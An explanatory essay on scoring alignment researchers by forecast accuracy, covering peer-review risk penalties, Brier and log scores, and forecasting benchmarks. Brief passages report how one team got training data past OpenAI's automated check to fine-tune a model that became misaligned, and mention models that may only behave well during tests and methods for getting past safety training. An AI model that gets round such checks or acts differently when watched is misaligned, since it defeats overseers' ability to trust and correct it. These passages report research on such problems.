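The Howard Hughes study does not establish that the NIH penalises risk, since NIH-funded scientists could have been more cautious for other reasons. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) tested directly for a penalty, using 103,164 funding periods for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, after allowing for differences between scientists, institutions and grants.

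| Measure of risk | Difference in renewal rate | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|
| Results included extreme successes or failures | −9.5 percentage points | 20.5% |
| Work disrupted existing knowledge | −11.1 percentage points | 24.4% |
| Scientist moved away from earlier work | −6.9 percentage points | 15.2% |
| Topic differed from what others in the field studied | −4.0 percentage points | 9.5% |

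The penalty was larger for new investigators. Novel research was more likely to win renewal overall, so reviewers did not simply dislike new ideas. A project that applies a reliable method to a new disease, for example, can be novel without being especially likely to fail.

Some penalty may be reasonable, because a funder shouldn't keep paying for every project that fails. But among the grants that were renewed, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that reviewers may have held risky work to too high a standard.

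The first measure is hard to interpret because it depends on how the earlier research turned out. If a project produced several failures and lost its funding, reviewers may have been reacting to the failures rather than to the risk. The measures based on a change of subject or an unusual topic avoid most of this problem, and they show smaller penalties. The study also covers only projects that initially won funding, so it misses any that reviewers rejected, or scientists never proposed, because they seemed too risky.

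The way agencies combine reviewers' scores may be part of the problem. According to *Choose Your Moments*, they typically use a simple average, which puts novel ideas at a disadvantage because reviewers are less likely to agree on them. A proposal that every reviewer scores 5 out of 10 gets the same average as one that half the reviewers score 9 and half score 1.

There is less evidence on how scientists respond. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of people funded by Fast Grants, a programme that funded research quickly during the Covid pandemic. Of the respondents, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Many said they would be more ambitious or test ideas that others thought unlikely to work. These are answers to a hypothetical question, and scientists have an obvious reason to say they want more freedom.

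### Deaths and papers compared with forecasts

States graded the surgeons in these studies on whether patients survived, and funders judged the scientists largely on what they produced. Neither group had to predict anything, and failure itself counted against them. A Brier score instead penalises uncertainty, so a project very likely to fail, which would endanger a grant, could be as safe for a forecaster as one almost certain to succeed. A project with even odds would be the worst choice.

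The problem of hidden information does carry over from surgery to research. Surgeons know things about their patients that the state's model leaves out, and they can use this knowledge to avoid patients whose risk the model understates. Researchers usually know more about their own experiments than an outsider who estimates how hard the results are to predict. If a funder scored them against such outsiders, they could choose experiments whose likely results they had already seen in an unpublished trial run.

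The size of the effect on alignment researchers is harder to predict, because it probably depends on what people stand to lose. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) discusses two studies of report cards and concludes that report cards affected the choice of patients only when the public could see them. New York's surgeons had their names and their patients' death rates published, and NIH-funded scientists could lose their laboratories. A researcher who received their prediction score only as private feedback would have much less reason to change projects, unless a funder later began using the score to decide whom to support.

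## Scoring alignment researchers on their own experiments

Alignment researchers have far more ideas than they can test, and they choose among them partly by what they call "taste", a judgment they can't fully explain. Experienced people often disagree about which ideas are promising, and it can take years to find out who was right.

One proposal is to ask researchers for advance predictions, which are probabilities they write down before anyone knows an experiment's result. If a researcher's probabilities prove accurate over many experiments, they probably understand the systems they study, even if they can't say how. Written predictions would also make it harder for researchers to misstate later what they had expected. Alignment researchers have accused one another of treating every convenient result as confirmation of a theory and explaining away the rest.

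### Who has proposed or tried it

No organisation seems to rank or pay alignment researchers by how well they predict their own results, but several practices come close. Some researchers write down probabilities before an experiment to guard against hindsight bias, and some invite readers to guess the results before publishing them. *Definitive confirmation of shard theory*, an April Fools' post about a real theory of how AI systems acquire goals, urges people to test how well they can predict current alignment results before making claims about far more capable systems.

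Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, explains in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that research taste is hard to check because testing an idea often takes months. A researcher therefore gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Olah suggests substitutes that take less work, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or watching what happens when somebody else tries one of your ideas.

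Slow feedback also makes scoring harder. A researcher who finishes four projects a year and makes five predictions about each needs five years to reach 100 predictions, and predictions about the same project tend to come true or fail together. Even 100 independent predictions are not always enough to distinguish skill from luck.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* that the shortage is of good questions, not good answers. Prediction sites mostly ask when AI will reach some level of ability, which rarely affects a researcher's daily work. Wentworth would rather know which recent papers will look correct and valuable in a year or two, or whether someone else will prove a certain conjecture if Wentworth doesn't work on it. Few of these questions have a clear test, so Wentworth suggests that researchers promise to judge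 them in a few years and open markets on their verdicts. A reader did so for several lines of research. Those markets forecast one person's later opinion, which may be better informed than the earlier one but could still be wrong.

In October 2025 the startup Geodesic used prediction markets to choose research projects for a training programme in Cambridge. Its *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes nine proposals in three groups. Traders bet on whether each project, if chosen, would lead to outcomes such as a forum post with at least 50 upvotes, a paper within nine months or acceptance at a leading conference. Geodesic planned to run the project with the best average forecast in each group, which favours projects that are likely to succeed. A commenter worried that people would start writing posts to attract upvotes. Geodesic replied that it was using upvotes only to compare a small number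 of ideas, and that participants gained nothing extra from them. It does not seem to have published the results by early December 2026.

Another approach measures research taste without waiting for results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety proposals, and tested whether AI models preferred the same ones. On 92 pairs, the estimated agreement between human researchers was 77%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on so few pairs. Because the method rewards agreement with established researchers, it can't identify a newcomer who is right when those researchers are wrong.

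Nobody seems to have published the objection that scoring researchers on their own experiments would push them towards incremental work. The closest complaints are the worry about upvotes and some alignment researchers' argument, in online discussions, that whoever thought of the experiment should get most of the credit for a successful prediction.

### Which experiments score best

A researcher who knows the true chance of a positive result, p, again has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). The table also shows the expected log score, where higher is better.

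| Chance of a positive result | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or 1% | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |

Scoring therefore encourages researchers to choose experiments whose results they can predict, whether successes or failures. A researcher who tries ten long shots, gives each a 10% chance of success and sees one succeed gets a Brier score of 0.09, the same as one who runs ten safe projects at 90% and sees one fail.

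In practice the two are not quite equal, because researchers affect their own results. Someone who forecasts a 10% chance of success scores 0.01 if the project fails and 0.81 if it works, so they have a reason to stop if the first attempt goes badly. Someone who forecasts 90% has a reason to continue, and may keep adjusting the experiment until it gives the result they predicted.

The log score shows most clearly what the researcher gives up by avoiding uncertain experiments. For a forecaster who knows the odds,

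expected log score = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) = −entropy of the result.

Entropy measures how uncertain a result is, which is also how much a person learns, on average, by finding it out. For a yes-or-no result, it is highest at even odds, at 0.69 nats, or one bit. An experiment at even odds gives about twice as much information about its own outcome as one at 90%, and about twelve times as much as one at 99%. Ranking researchers by their average log score therefore puts those who run the most uncertain experiments at the bottom, even if they all forecast perfectly. The Brier score gives the same order on yes-or-no questions.

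This is a problem if the score is meant to measure taste. *You Can't Skip Exploration* describes taste as a sense for which experiments are likely to be interesting or informative. A researcher with excellent taste will often choose experiments whose results they can't predict, so they will have a worse average score than an equally knowledgeable colleague who repeats safe ones.

The score can also affect the order of work within a project. Suppose a project needs both an easy step with a 95% chance of working and a hard step with a 50% chance. It usually makes sense to start with the hard step, since half the time it fails and the researcher can skip the easy one. But a skipped step produces no forecast to score. Over many such projects, a researcher who starts with the hard step can expect an average Brier score of 0.183. One who starts with the easy step can expect a better score, 0.146,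 because they do the easy step every time, even when the hard step then fails and the work is wasted.

### Information and its value for safety

An uncertain result does not necessarily tell anyone something useful. Suppose a new training method seems to stop an AI model from lying. Researchers think it equally likely that the method removed the lying and that it only taught the model to behave during tests. How much an experiment tells them about this question is

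information gained = entropy of the result − average entropy of the result once the answer is known.

The table compares three experiments.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if the lying is gone | Chance if it is only hidden | Entropy of the result | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try situations that the model can't tell from real use | 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Repeat the original test | 95% | 85% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
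| Train two copies and see which one finishes first | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |

The first and third experiments are equally hard to predict, but the third provides no information about lying. The entropy of an experiment's result is only an upper limit on how much the result can reveal about another question. A researcher who avoids uncertain results loses nothing by skipping experiments like the third, but also skips all those like the first. Repeating the original test gives the best expected score of the three, but only about one twenty-fifth as much information as the first experiment.

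An experiment's value may also have little to do with how much information it is expected to provide. Suppose a company is about to rely on a system that monitors its AI models for sabotage. There is a 2% chance that the system has a flaw that would cost $100 million, and a test would certainly find it. The test's result is highly predictable, with an expected Brier score of 0.02, yet the test is worth $2 million on average. Plenty of important safety work is like this, and a scoring rule that favoured predictable results would not harm it.

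Alignment researchers disagree about which uncertain results matter. One such result was whether larger models perform better or worse in situations unlike their training data. Some machine-learning researchers would have bet on each side, so the answer was informative. Some people thought it was important, while others didn't see how either answer could affect their plans for controlling far more capable AI. The second group tends to regard most experiments on current models as either predictable or irrelevant. They might think none of those experiments worth running and still forecast the results very well, so a prediction score can't show whether they are right about the experiments' value.

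### The predictions two projects would allow

Incremental projects can be well worth doing. A typical one might adapt a probe that works on one AI model to the next version. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect things such as harmful requests. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that probes are "really simple, really boring" and actually work.

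An exploratory project led to the discovery of emergent misalignment, one of the field's best-known surprises. According to *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, a first-hand account, the researchers wanted to know whether a model trained to write insecure code could report doing so. The experiment had low priority and had already failed once, because OpenAI's automated check rejected the training data. One researcher removed suspicious examples, asked GPT-4o to rate the rest from 0 to 100 for suspiciousness, and searched for the cutoff that kept the most examples while passing the check.

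The researcher then asked the trained model how aligned it was with human values, and was surprised that it rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. A colleague suggested checking whether it was really misaligned. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when the two asked for three of its thoughts about humans and AIs, one of its answers was clearly misaligned. The team had found that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

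The table gives predictions each team could have written at the start. The probabilities are invented, and the expected scores assume they are correct.

| Project | Advance prediction | Probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | It will detect harmful requests better than chance | 98% | 0.020 |
| Probe | It will catch at least 90% of them, with few false alarms | 85% | 0.128 |
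| Probe | Its accuracy will be within five points of its accuracy on the old model | 80% | 0.160 |
| Insecure code | The training data will pass the automated check | 50% | 0.250 |
| Insecure code | The model will say that its code is insecure | 40% | 0.240 |
| Insecure code | A larger model will say so more often than a smaller one | 65% | 0.228 |

The probe team can expect an average score of 0.10 and the insecure-code team 0.24, although both know the odds exactly. The probe team would have to miss the true odds by about 37 percentage points on every forecast to score as badly as the insecure-code team.

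None of the three insecure-code predictions was about the discovery, so the team could have scored perfectly on all of them without getting any credit for making it. If someone had thought to ask whether the model would give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the team had said 3%, the discovery would have added a Brier score of 0.94 to the team's record. For a researcher with 20 earlier forecasts averaging 0.10, the most important result of their year would have worsened that average to 0.14.

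According to the account, the team could also easily have missed the effect. It was very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, and the team's final version of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. If the early wording got misaligned answers equally often, asking ten times would have had only a 40% chance of producing at least one.

### How the pressure builds against new problems

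Researchers who adapt a probe can look up how often earlier probes worked. If 18 of 20 did, they can forecast about a 90% chance of success and expect a Brier score near 0.09. On a new kind of problem, they may have no idea of the probability of success, p. If every value of p from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, their best forecast is 50%, and they can expect a score of 0.25. About 0.17 of that comes from the uncertainty that would remain if they knew p, and about 0.08 comes from not knowing p.

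Past surprises are too rare to supply base rates. *Training Model to Predict Its Own Generalization* describes an attempt to teach AI models to forecast how training on certain examples would change them. The method beat simpler ones on less surprising cases, but the researchers couldn't test it on results that were truly hard to predict, because smaller models could reproduce too few of them.

They counted emergent misalignment among the less surprising cases. Once one team had published the effect, others could forecast something like it, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* released models and data for studying it further. Later teams are more likely to predict correctly and can word their questions more clearly than the first team could, so a researcher who cared about their score would wait for somebody else to go first.

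Novelty doesn't always hurt a score. If a researcher is sure that nine out of ten of their strange ideas will fail, they can forecast a 10% chance of success for each and score well. Scoring instead discourages work on problems whose odds are middling or unknown, and open-ended exploration that yields few questions to forecast. A researcher can reduce this pressure by forecasting easier questions about a risky experiment, such as whether it will finish by June. They can then still run the experiment, but the score becomes useless as evidence of their research taste. If a funder requires a forecast of the main result, researchers can improve their expected scores only by forecasting better or choosing different projects.

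It is unclear how much harm would result if researchers let scores guide their choice of experiments. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021) simulated groups of scientists who ran experiments, formed theories and learned from one another. Those who chose experiments at random developed more accurate theories than those who tried to confirm a theory, refute one or settle a disagreement. This suggests that choosing experiments by a deliberate rule can mislead scientists about the world. But none of these rules was to choose experiments with predictable results, and real alignment experiments cost too much to pick at random.

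### Low stakes and existing incentives

A private score might leave researchers' choices unchanged. Open Philanthropy's staff, who saw their own accuracy figures, made few near-certain predictions.

But the proposal is to treat accuracy as evidence of a researcher's judgment. Low stakes are a good reason to allow a private record, but a poor reason to allow that record to be used in allocating grants.

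Scoring would put a different pressure on researchers than publication and funding do, though defenders could also say that these already favour safe work, as the lower renewal rates for riskier biomedical grants suggest, so another small push would hardly matter. Suppose a funder rates each project by its chance of success, then decides to subtract the expected Brier score.

| Chance of success | Rating by success alone | Rating after subtracting the Brier score |
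|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The Brier score increases the safe project's lead over the one at even odds from 0.40 to 0.56, which makes the existing bias worse. The safe project's lead over the long shot stays at 0.80 because the two projects have the same Brier score. If the funder gave the Brier score more than two and a half times as much weight, it would prefer the long shot to the project at even odds.

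Forecasts could help long shots if the funder considered them when judging failures. A researcher who gave their experiment a 10% chance of success and failed has shown that they understood the risk, and the funder could decide not to hold the failure against them. But the funder would have to change how it treats failure, and adding a forecasting score to its existing criteria would not do that.

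### Credit for calling a surprise

Accurately forecasting a result that surprises everyone else is strong evidence of understanding, which is the best argument for scoring researchers. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment ran a small survey before publishing that described the experiment without revealing the result. Owain Evans, one of them, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that people did not expect the result.

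Suppose most of the people surveyed gave the result a 5% chance and one gave it 60%. The result is twelve times as likely under the second forecast, so anyone who had thought the two views equally plausible should now favour the second by twelve to one. A few results like that would be better evidence of somebody's judgment than a hundred correct forecasts about routine probes.

A plain Brier average would give little credit to the person who said 60%. Their score of 0.16 is far better than the 0.90 of those who said 5%, but worse than the probe team's average of 0.10. To reward them, the scorer has to compare them with other people who forecast the same result.

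A scorer needs each researcher's whole record, including the failed predictions. If 20 researchers each bet on a different surprise with an independent 5% chance of happening, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be right and look unusually insightful. A researcher who says 60% for every such surprise can expect a Brier score of 0.35, while one who correctly says 5% can expect 0.0475 (lower is better). But the scorer can't detect the poor forecasting if the researcher publicises only the successes.

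The survey also gave its respondents a large hint, because they only had to judge a result that somebody had described to them, while the team had to stumble on the idea of looking for it. In a comment on Wentworth's post, a member of Manifold's staff said that a question conveys many more bits of information about the world than its answer does. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit. The researcher who picked the right question out of thousands may have contributed much more, and no scoring rule for probabilities measures that contribution.

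### Programmes that make no predictions

Some research programmes may deserve to be pressed for predictions. If a group has worked for years on a theory of how advanced AI will behave and can't name any observation that would count against it, a funder has little reason to trust the group's research taste. Having to write down even one prediction might show the group that its theory rules out less than members thought.

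Part of the field has already moved towards work with clearer tests. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a team that gave up on fully reverse-engineering AI models and now checks its methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the safety problems it cares about. The team did this to have more impact, not to improve a forecasting record.

But a clear test may still have an unpredictable result. A team can use a proxy task to learn within a week whether its method works, even if the chance of success beforehand is 50%. Requiring predictions would push researchers in vague programmes to say what they expect, but rewarding accurate predictions would also discourage this team from trying its method. A funder that mainly wants to expose empty theories could ask for predictions, publish them next to the results, and leave the average score out of its decisions.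 Even then, early theoretical work might need more patience, since researchers sometimes spend years finding out what their theory predicts. In the meantime, they could forecast smaller steps, such as whether they will prove a particular conjecture within a year.

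## Scoring researchers on questions they did not choose

A funder could ask all researchers to predict the same results from other people's experiments, so that scoring their forecasts doesn't influence which projects they choose. The unavoidable part of the expected Brier score, p(1 − p), is then the same for everyone, and a researcher who spends the year on long shots is at no disadvantage to one who adapts probes. Social scientists have run exercises like this for about a decade, and there are now similar question sets about AI research.

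### Fifteen results from one experiment

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) recruited nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point each time. Each worker got one of 18 incentives at random, such as a bonus of 10 cents per 100 points or a donation to charity. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the average scores for three incentives and asked them to forecast the other 15. The researchers did not look at those 15 results until the experts had answered.

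Five participants, drawn at random, each received $1,000 minus one dollar for every 200 points of their average squared error. Someone who was 100 points off on every forecast would get $950. The prizes did not go to the five most accurate people because that could have encouraged gambling.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Experts with more citations did no better, and neither did those who had written about the type of incentive in question. Accuracy on one incentive predicted accuracy on the others, but only weakly among the experts. An expert who was 100 points closer on one forecast was, on average, about 9 points closer on the rest, and the average error was about 170 points.

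Some of the link between a person's accuracy on one incentive and their accuracy on the rest may come from a single mistake. Anyone who overestimates how fast people can press keys will be too high on all 15 forecasts. When DellaVigna and Pope looked only at whether people ranked the incentives correctly, students and online workers did as well as the experts, and accuracy on one incentive was a weaker guide to accuracy on the others. A funder would learn more about researchers by asking them to forecast 15 separate experiments instead of 15 versions of the same one.

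### The Social Science Prediction Platform

Researchers post studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform before anyone knows the results, and other people predict the results. The platform has collected 76,313 predictions on 150 studies.

Forecasters on the Social Science Prediction Platform could at first choose their studies. The platform's *Forecaster Incentives* (2022) offered $100 for every ten surveys completed and $500 to each of the 20 people who completed the most, with nothing extra for accuracy. That scheme ended in September 2023. The current panel is closer to a compulsory set of questions, since members must forecast at least 80% of the projects posted in each six-month period, according to the platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*. They earn $200 per period, and after a year those in the more accurate half get another $300.

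The 80% rule still lets forecasters choose which projects to skip. Suppose they had to give a probability for each project, and a perfect forecaster expected a Brier score of 0.15 on 16 of them and 0.25 on the other four. Skipping those four would improve the forecaster's expected average from 0.17 to 0.15. The bonus also gives people just below the middle a reason to gamble, since they lose nothing by falling further behind.

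In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. People who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, so the forecasts measure some lasting ability. Expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

On average, forecasters also overestimated the treatments' effects. A forecaster could therefore beat their peers by making every forecast a little smaller, without understanding any particular study. General scepticism is useful, and DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts this way when planning experiments. But a funder looking for insight should also compare each researcher's accuracy with that of a simple rule that shrinks the average forecast.

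### Which of two AI methods will work better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of questions built from conference papers. For each question, the forecaster reads descriptions of two methods for the same goal, such as getting past an AI model's safety training, and predicts which did better on most of the tests in a paper. Both methods come from the same paper, so differences between laboratories don't affect the answer.

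Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics in language-model research, to judge 45 pairs. The majority answer was right on 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as chance. The team had also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for papers. This system got 64.4% right. The difference is only seven pairs (29 against 22), so luck may account for some of it. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts did not attempt, the system got 77% right.

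The best expert on each topic did better, with 60.0% overall, but Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their scores on the same pairs. There were nine pairs per topic on average. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best will get about 69% on average, so the 60.0% is no evidence that some experts had better judgment than others.

A funder would need a much longer test, because if 25 researchers each guessed at random on all 45 pairs, about three of them would score 60% or more. Writing more questions need not be expensive. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a large set of similar pairs taken from public leaderboards.

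### Predicting misalignment before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the closest thing to a ready-made set of questions for alignment researchers. Its more than 5,000 questions ask whether training a given AI model on a given dataset will worsen a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. They combine 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults. Chen and colleagues found the answers by training the models and giving them multiple-choice tests before and after.

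The answer was yes for about 22% of the questions in the final test, so a forecaster who always said 22% would have a Brier score of about 0.17 (lower is better). The best system scored 0.134. It used an AI model to read the training data and rate how strongly the data encouraged bad behaviour, then combined those ratings with past results. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same information but had to combine it without training on past results, and it scored 0.206, worse than always saying 22%.

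Chen and colleagues compared AI systems and simple statistical rules, so it is unclear how well alignment researchers would do. The 5,000 questions would also reveal less about a person than 5,000 independent questions would. The choice of dataset influenced the results more than the model or the fault did, so someone who misjudges one dataset is likely to miss many questions at once.

### Giving everyone the same questions or a random sample

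The simplest design to score requires every researcher to answer the same questions, but answering them takes time. Wen and colleagues' experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and at that rate 100 questions would take 15 hours.

A funder could instead give each researcher a random sample from a large pool. Nobody could pick easy questions, but some researchers would get more of them by luck. Suppose half the pool has an expected score of 0.05 and half 0.25. With 40 questions each, a researcher's average expected score would typically differ from the pool's by about 0.016, which is more than the 0.01 penalty for being ten percentage points off on every question. Subtracting the average score of other people on the same questions would remove most of this luck.

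Relative scoring would be weaker without random assignment, because researchers could look for questions on which their peers were badly wrong, as forecasters can on Good Judgment Open. Random assignment with relative scores seems the best compromise when nobody has time to answer every question. The funder would need to avoid assigning researchers questions about their own experiments or those of close colleagues.

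Neither design prevents researchers from asking an AI system for the answers. If the system predicts better than they do, as it may have in Wen and colleagues' test, the ranking will partly reflect who used it. The funder could give everyone the same AI forecast and score only how much each researcher improves on it.

### Asking outsiders to forecast the same experiment

Another design lets researchers forecast their own experiments but compares them with outsiders who forecast the same results. If the true probability is p, the researcher says p and the outsiders say o, then

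expected gain over the outsiders = (p − o)².

| Experiment | Outsiders | Researcher, correctly | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine test of a probe | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| New method that nobody can call | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| New method that the researcher understands better | 50% | 90% | 0.16 |
| Long shot that others dismiss | 5% | 60% | 0.30 |

In the third row, the outsiders expect a Brier score of 0.25 and the researcher expects 0.09, a gain of 0.16. Researchers gain nothing from a project that everyone can see is safe, and they aren't penalized for choosing one at even odds. The design rewards a researcher for knowing something that others don't, which is much closer to what people mean by research taste.

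Researchers can also get that knowledge from an unreported pilot run. Suppose everyone, including the researcher, gives an experiment a 50% chance of success. The researcher then privately runs a small version whose result matches the full experiment's nine times out of ten. They can forecast 90% if the pilot succeeds and 10% if it fails, and again expect to gain 0.16, although they began with no more insight than outsiders.

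A funder shouldn't discourage pilot runs, because pilots help people choose experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent help deciding which of its ideas to test. The agent's average benchmark score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when another model judged the ideas from their plans and code, and to 0.729 when that model could also run pilots.

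Telling the outsiders about the pilot may not be enough. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study that asked academics and policy workers to forecast a field trial. Some of them, chosen at random, were told that a pilot had found no effect. This did not change their forecasts, and self-described experts in the area were especially resistant. If outsiders still say 50% after a failed pilot, a researcher can gain 0.16 just by believing the pilot and saying 10%.

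Recording everyone's forecasts before anyone runs a pilot would be safer, but this is hard to enforce when many AI experiments are quick and cheap.

### How AI models did on their own experiments

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) used outside forecasts to test AI models as researchers. Six models read recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments, set a threshold that each result had to pass, and gave the probability that it would. Other AI agents tried to run all 415 experiments, so the proposer could neither drop a disappointing one nor adjust it until it passed. The main outside forecast came from a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written plans. Kanke also averaged the forecasts of outside copies of all six models. The table gives Brier scores for three of the models.

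| Model | Experiments that passed | Its own forecasts | Fresh copy of the model | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.205 |

Astra's Brier score on its own experiments is much better than Fable's, but Astra set strict thresholds that its experiments rarely passed, which made their results easier to predict. Compared with fresh copies of themselves, Fable did better by 0.019 and Astra did worse by 0.003. Compared with the six-model average, Astra did better by 0.013 and Fable did worse by 0.017. The ranking therefore depends on which outside forecasters are used for comparison, and with about 70 experiments per model, these small gaps could be luck. A funder would need to choose the outside forecasters in advance and use the same ones for everyone.

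Across all the experiments, the proposers beat their fresh copies by only 0.006, which could also be luck. The gap may be small because each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, which left the proposer with little private information. Funders could ask human researchers for equally complete plans. Otherwise a researcher could gain an advantage by describing an experiment too vaguely for outsiders to forecast it well.

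### Forecasting results and finding good problems

Someone may be good at predicting other people's experiments without having good ideas of their own. Kanke's data allow a rough check, because every model also forecast the full set of experiments as an outsider. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.181 and 0.182. But AI reviewers judged that 42 of Sol's 70 proposals went beyond the original paper in non-obvious ways, compared with 10 of Opus's 65.

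Forecasting accuracy therefore did not reflect a large difference in the kind of experiment each model proposed. It is less clear which model had better taste, because the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for Opus's experiments than for Sol's. The reviewers were also AI models, including Opus and Sol. Results from six AI models are weak evidence about people.

A funder could also give everyone the same problem and score their progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight machine-learning tasks. A person or an AI model designs the experiments, and a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them. The score depends on how quickly the experiments lead to a good solution, so choosing an uncertain experiment carries no penalty if it helps. Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best human experts with less than half the computing time. But each human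 attempt cost about $9,000 on average, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the test doesn't measure whether someone can pick a problem worth solving.

They still consider forecasting useful, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it and can spend the time on experiments whose results are uncertain. A good forecasting score might then indicate a useful skill, as long as researchers earn it by predicting the results of other people's experiments.

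*Predictive Credit* (2026) measures how much an AI research agent's explanation improves forecasts of an experiment's results. The same approach might help identify human researchers whose theories make other people's predictions more accurate.

### Who writes the questions

Philip Tetlock and colleagues describe a tension between rigour and relevance in forecasting tournaments. Organisers need questions that resolve quickly and clearly, but the questions people care about most are often vague or slow to resolve. Whoever writes a common set of questions for alignment researchers will face the same trade-off.

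The existing question sets favour results that can be scored rigorously. Wen and colleagues excluded papers that mainly tried to rethink or understand a topic, along with comparisons that ended in a tie. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a program can usually score in under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, two AI models became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove harmful examples from training data. In most cases this improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether it helped in open-ended conversations. A researcher could predict multiple-choice results well without being able to predict how a model would behave in real use.

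Small decisions about wording can also determine whether a prediction passes. In Kanke's study, four proposals tested much the same hypothesis about one paper, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three proposals used a threshold of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth used eight and failed.

One suggestion from an online discussion of forecasting is to have a separate team extract every answerable question from a newspaper and give forecasters a random few each day. Forecasters then couldn't build a reputation by choosing easy questions. For alignment research, the team could draw questions from experiments that laboratories had registered but not yet finished. Social science has begun to build a similar supply of unfinished studies. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Newsletters*, the Journal of Development Economics encourages authors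 to post studies that it has accepted before the results are in, and two foundations invite the researchers they fund to do the same.

Drawing questions from published papers would be easier, but it would miss many experiments that failed. People who already know the results may also prefer to ask about the surprising ones, and forecasters would soon learn to bet on surprises. A random draw avoids this, but it may include few surprises. If one experiment in 50 has a result that almost nobody expected, a set of 100 would contain about two, too few to show who can predict such results.
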